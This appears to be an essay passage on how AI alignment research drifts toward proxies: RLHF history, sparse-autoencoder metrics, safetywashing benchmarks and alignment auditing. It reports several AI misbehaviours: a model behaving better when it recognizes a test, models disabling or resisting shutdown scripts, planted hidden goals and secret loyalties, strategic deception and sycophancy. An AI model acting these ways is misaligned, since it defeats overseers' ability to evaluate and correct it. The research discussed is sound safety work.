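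One commenter objected that divided groups are usually easier to take over, citing the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The writer agreed that more coordination could also work, such as through formal membership or something like courts, but thought the worst arrangement was a loose movement that follows whoever has the most prestige. The field's name may already have drifted from its original meaning. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people worried about extinction called their cause "AI safety" until groups with smaller concerns took up the term, then switched to "AI alignment" and lost that term too.

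Ngo gives figures for how prestige affected funding. In the opening post of his series, he recounts that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy long treated MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it. After Karnofsky came to take the risk seriously, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The following year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey explained in 2017 why MIRI should not get much more, noting that its research had won little support among AI researchers.

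Expert support is normally a useful proxy, but it was a poor one here because few of those experts took the risk seriously. The grant to OpenAI also came with a seat on its board, which might have let Karnofsky influence the company, so prestige was not the only consideration. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, replied that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money would have paid for that. Ngo questioned whether this was still MIRI's plan in 2016.

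### Pessimization

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes a stronger charge than dilution. He writes that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities, but that its members instead did much of the work that set off the race to build more powerful systems. Ngo calls this "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, though not necessarily the worst possible result.

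Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, then a leading alignment researcher at OpenAI, and others justified RLHF as a first step toward scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In Ngo's telling, the next step more or less never came, while RLHF helped turn language models into products. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Colleagues had defended WebGPT as an alignment project because being able to look things up should make a model more honest. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," Demis Hassabis said at DeepMind of Sparrow, its RLHF-trained chatbot.

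If that history is right, RLHF looks a lot like a lost purpose, because people kept improving an intermediate step after the plan behind it had faded. The Anthropic lead defended the order of work by arguing that if debate had seemed to succeed without anyone studying RLHF first, researchers could not have known whether the success came from the arguments or just from the human ratings. That is a good reason to begin with RLHF, but it doesn't explain why the later steps got so much less attention.

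Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo responds with an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He also reports the researcher Beth Barnes's objection that the small model had probably overfitted to those raters' tastes. Neither argument shows how soon a rival would have released something similar.

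Ngo is more persuasive about "overhangs", which are stocks of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make later progress dangerously sudden. Some safety researchers argued for faster progress now so that less of an overhang would build up. Ngo noticed that people justified speeding up the input they worked on by assuming that some other input would still limit progress. If enough people reason this way, no input is left to limit it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply. The Anthropic lead, who disagreed with much else, also thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

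Ngo's account relies on his memory, published statements and two recent books, and he attributes motives that he can't observe. He has already retracted a claim that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back an important paper on scaling. But some of his testimony is against himself, including his discovery that he had once strongly downvoted a post criticizing the field's silence about AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

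### What the replies get right

One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the poor result, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. Anyone who drew attention to the importance of advanced AI would also inspire some people to build it. If so, even a well-run field might have advanced capabilities more than alignment, so the outcome alone would not show that its members had lost sight of their purpose.

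The Anthropic lead asked for a fuller account of the benefits. Current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they help with tasks that have no easily checked answer. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly reports that more capable models have become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected but attributes most of this to luck. He doesn't think anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

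The point about counterfactuals doesn't undermine this narrower claim, but the point about difficulty partly does. If capabilities were easier, a trustworthy person could have ended up with the same result. Ngo therefore has to rely more on the evidence of rationalization, such as the overhang arguments, than on the outcome.

A researcher from a Prague group that studies complex systems said that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts and other ways to make them more capable. The group did not write up any of these ideas because doing so might have sped up AI. Afterward it had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. The researcher also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for integrity because he joined OpenAI and then left, and that somebody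 with the foresight never to join would have gone unnoticed.

Another commenter suggested that researchers publish an encrypted fingerprint of each idea they withhold and reveal the idea once others have found it. The objection was that proving the idea was good would take a lot of work, perhaps even experiments. Withholding ideas is therefore even harder to reward than safety research, which produces written work.

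### Drift or a change of mind

Researchers should sometimes change strategy, and the new strategy may happen to be better rewarded. Ngo suggests that people state their cruxes, the beliefs on which a decision depends, and then say publicly when those beliefs prove false or change. He thinks Anthropic's leaders originally intended not to push the frontier of capabilities. If Amodei had discussed that intention openly, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company pushed the frontier.

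The overhang argument is an example of how the test might work. Someone who sped up software development because they expected scarce chips to limit progress should reconsider if they come to believe that software alone could produce a runaway acceleration. They may have changed strategy for good reasons if they explain why the work is still worthwhile, but drift is more likely if they carry on and find a new justification each time an old one fails. As Hanson warned, an outsider also has to know which purpose to test against, and Ngo notes that different people at Anthropic talk about alignment, beating OpenAI and beating China.

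Adrià Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, quit his AI safety job when he no longer saw a reason to continue. He told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, as he thought current methods would be enough. He may be wrong about the methods, but quitting for that reason is the opposite of a lost purpose.

Fixed principles might be harder to bend than predictions about consequences. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's series pointed out that people can also rationalize by choosing convenient principles or reinterpreting the ones they have. They may agree that integrity matters and still disagree about whether it permits working on capabilities. Another replied that a community that commits to certain rules early will find them hard to abandon, whereas it can change its forecasts every month and attribute the changes to new evidence.

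## Measures of research progress that replace the goal

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI models. They have no list of a model's true concepts to check their findings against, so in 2023 and 2024 many of them worked on improving scores they could calculate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did the same until it tested whether better scores had produced more useful tools.

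### Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction loss

A language model turns each word or part of a word it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers at each layer. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated ideas. Many researchers suspect that a model can represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, with each concept forming a pattern across the whole list.

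A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find those patterns. It approximates each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which for Gemma 2 2B might contain 73,728 of them. If x is the original list, d_j is a pattern and z_j is its strength, the approximation is x̂ = Σ z_j d_j, with most z_j equal to zero. Standard training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|. The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the approximation is from the original, and the second penalizes using many patterns at once. Researchers hoped that if an SAE could rebuild the activations accurately from only a few patterns, those patterns would be the model's own concepts.

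*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others, as in real models. Researchers want SAEs to find such patterns. Four SAE designs reconstructed the activations equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance, but one found 43% of the patterns while the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Missing the rare patterns could matter a lot for safety, since a model might seldom use a concept such as deceiving its overseers.

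Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and made "significant tactical errors". The team had found designs with lower error, but could not say how low the error needed to be or what lowering it would let anyone do. One commenter, a longtime skeptic, thought the disappointment was foreseeable and blamed the field's "genius worship culture". The team's own explanation is that it measured progress by the wrong thing.

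### DeepMind's tests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2025 that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a real advance, they should help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a detector built from a few meaningful patterns to ignore accidental quirks of the training examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

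The team compared SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation, all run through the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

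The score was the probability that a detector would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE pattern couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 patterns fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

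The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximations instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information the probes needed for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help clean the data. One SAE pattern responded to question marks, which separated harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw in the data also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. In hindsight, the team was also unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a probe at this task.

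One task could not settle the matter, but other studies found similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared detectors on 113 datasets and found that SAEs beat the simpler methods on only 2.2% of them. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on that study, so it is not fully independent. Other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. The DeepMind team then gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still uses SAEs to explore unexplained behavior. The work had not quite become a lost purpose, because the team still wanted to understand models and changed course once it had better evidence.

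### From a theory of change to a proxy task

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now recommends planning a focused project in four steps, and uses models that act differently when tested as its example problem.

1. Start with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the work will help. People need to know whether future AI systems are aligned, so they need tests that work on those systems.
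2. Pick a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on that path. Here it is to stop models acting differently when tested.
3. Find a proxy task that researchers can try today and that tracks progress toward the North Star. In this case they take a current model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, and try to suppress the effect.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if they fail.

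When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When the team subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, they did no better than this simple method.

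The 0% result was a proxy that had failed, and the 8% needs checking too. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused the misbehavior, rather than revealing what the model would do when it thought nobody was testing it. DeepMind doesn't think this happened but recommends looking for such side effects.

The four steps are also tidier than what happened. By DeepMind's own account, the Anthropic project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the search. Trying to raise the misbehavior rate would have been a mistake, because researchers could do that just by making the model worse. The example is therefore good evidence that a concrete task can confirm a discovery, but weak evidence that starting from a theory of change leads to one.

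A second example better supports starting with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

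### Can a plan lead to a breakthrough?

A proxy task can drift just as reconstruction loss did. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team's test for a proxy task is whether success would make researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. The team also advises researchers to keep asking how the task and the North Star could diverge, and to change the task when they do. Researchers must first notice the divergence, which is hard when the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet.

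One commenter gave an example of how a measure of progress might diverge from the goal. Researchers can sometimes get a current model to reveal a secret by writing the opening words of its answer, but this may work only because current models don't detect the trick. The commenter suggested building knowledge of the trick into test models. DeepMind's side replied that natural behavior in real models is a better guide when it is available.

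Another critique, the Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the field measures progress in two ways, by how well it understands models and by how much it improves a practical result. Working with a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, but under DeepMind's approach it has to compete with methods that don't involve internals at all. The post warns that work that teaches people something about the model but improves no metric may then disappear.

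A measure could replace the goal through selection alone, as in Wentworth's account of why researchers end up on easy problems. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to identify it. A team can also predict what will happen when it changes part of the model, then check. These tasks reward understanding, but only the kinds that someone has thought of a way to test.

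Richard Ngo went further in a comment on the post, objecting that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo thinks that asking for results within ten years, as DeepMind does, steers people away from such discoveries.

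Newton and Darwin are good examples of what a plan might have missed, but people remember them because they succeeded, so we can learn little from them about how often open-ended curiosity leads nowhere. One participant in the discussion replied that most progress is incremental, and that incremental work could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody develops a deep theory of intelligence. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries the participants.

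Ngo also suggested that the research in the worked example, on stopping models from acting differently when tested, might become a way to produce evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders without making any model safer. He added that he found DeepMind's approach more principled than much of the other work he was criticizing.

The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some of the field to work this way, but think too many researchers already do because they enjoy it. For exploratory projects, the team suggests starting with something likely to matter, such as deception in a deployed model, following one's curiosity for a fixed period, and ending with the proxy task as a check.

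For instance, two researchers the team supervised were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across patterns that seemed to show whether a model knew any facts about a person or thing. By strengthening these patterns, they could make the model invent an answer, or make it say "I don't know" to an easy question. This unplanned test gave them evidence that the patterns mattered.

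### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates which benchmarks allow this.

They gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. The score was the first principal component of the results, meaning the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71% for the 26 chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark, where higher scores always represented safer behavior. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

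| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less social stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
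| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. On several others, more capable models did worse, so better capabilities would be hard to mistake for better safety.

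The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of this for which lower is better, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always gives 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

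Good instructions for using a benchmark don't always prevent its misuse. One part of BBQ, a test for social bias, contains questions with clear answers, which its designers meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Truthfulness may matter for safety and also improve as models become more capable, though in that case researchers might do better to work on problems that won't improve by themselves. The Brier score is still fine for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile. The figures come from models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and may be different for current ones.

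Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. These reasons are plausible, but the correlations show only that the benchmarks could mislead people, not why anyone chose them.

### The case for more metrics

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that researchers who have no agreed measure of progress end up judging their work by how well people receive a paper and by what a few prominent researchers think. This may make them more likely to pursue publication and status. By contrast, people who design model architectures or make AI systems run faster have metrics that most of their colleagues trust.

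Marks works on alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behavior. Anthropic has built AI agents that do this automatically. Marks proposes judging a new auditing tool by whether it helps such an agent find problems in a standard set of test models. For example, a researcher with a new method for comparing two versions of a model could give the method to the agent and see whether the agent finds more problems with it.

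He also gives reasons not to trust the number yet. There was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and building it had taken the equivalent of 8–12 months of full-time work. His team had to use it both to develop the agents and to evaluate them, which he calls "a massive no-no". Tools that find planted problems might also miss problems that arise naturally. He suggests also testing the tools on known faults in released models, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

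Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms, because great science produces new concepts that existing measures can't assess. He argued that physicists after Galileo wouldn't have known which number to organize their work around. Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none but said that Ngo hadn't shown this one to be bad. Marks also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did by building the atomic bomb.

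More test models have since become available. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-wrote, released 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, that the models do not confess to when asked. This makes it easier to hold some models back for the final test. But the hidden behaviors were all planted, so Marks's concern about natural ones remains. One commenter on his proposal said they would hesitate to trust a new model even if the audits found every planted problem, because a capable system might exploit whatever the audits fail to measure.

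### Checks against drift

The best-supported check is to compare a new method with simple ones that researchers have tried just as hard to improve. Kantamneni and colleagues first let only the SAE-based detectors use a whole prompt instead of its last token. These detectors beat the simpler ones on 19.6% of 60 datasets, which looked promising. When the simpler detectors could use the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7%.

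Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs whose patterns had to stay close to random starting points and others with parts fixed at random values. These did about as well as normal SAEs on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the patterns seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's real concepts.

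Good evidence also supports testing on unfamiliar examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a pattern that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. DeepMind's harmful-request detectors had a similar weakness, which the validation prompts alone would not have revealed.

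Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Their results show that measuring this correlation can expose a misleading benchmark, and that intuition is a poor substitute. They did not test whether reporting it would change what companies advertise or what researchers work on.

The evidence for stopping rules is much weaker. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. If people still have no proxy task by then, the team advises them to extend the deadline only once and to discuss the project with somebody outside it. The team offers no data for the two-week figure, and one of its own examples counts against applying it strictly. In a project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they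 found a promising direction in the activations. The team thinks that people with unusually good judgment and early access to new models can set looser limits. It says others may also continue past the deadline if they have ideas or see progress, but they should "consciously decide to, rather than drifting".
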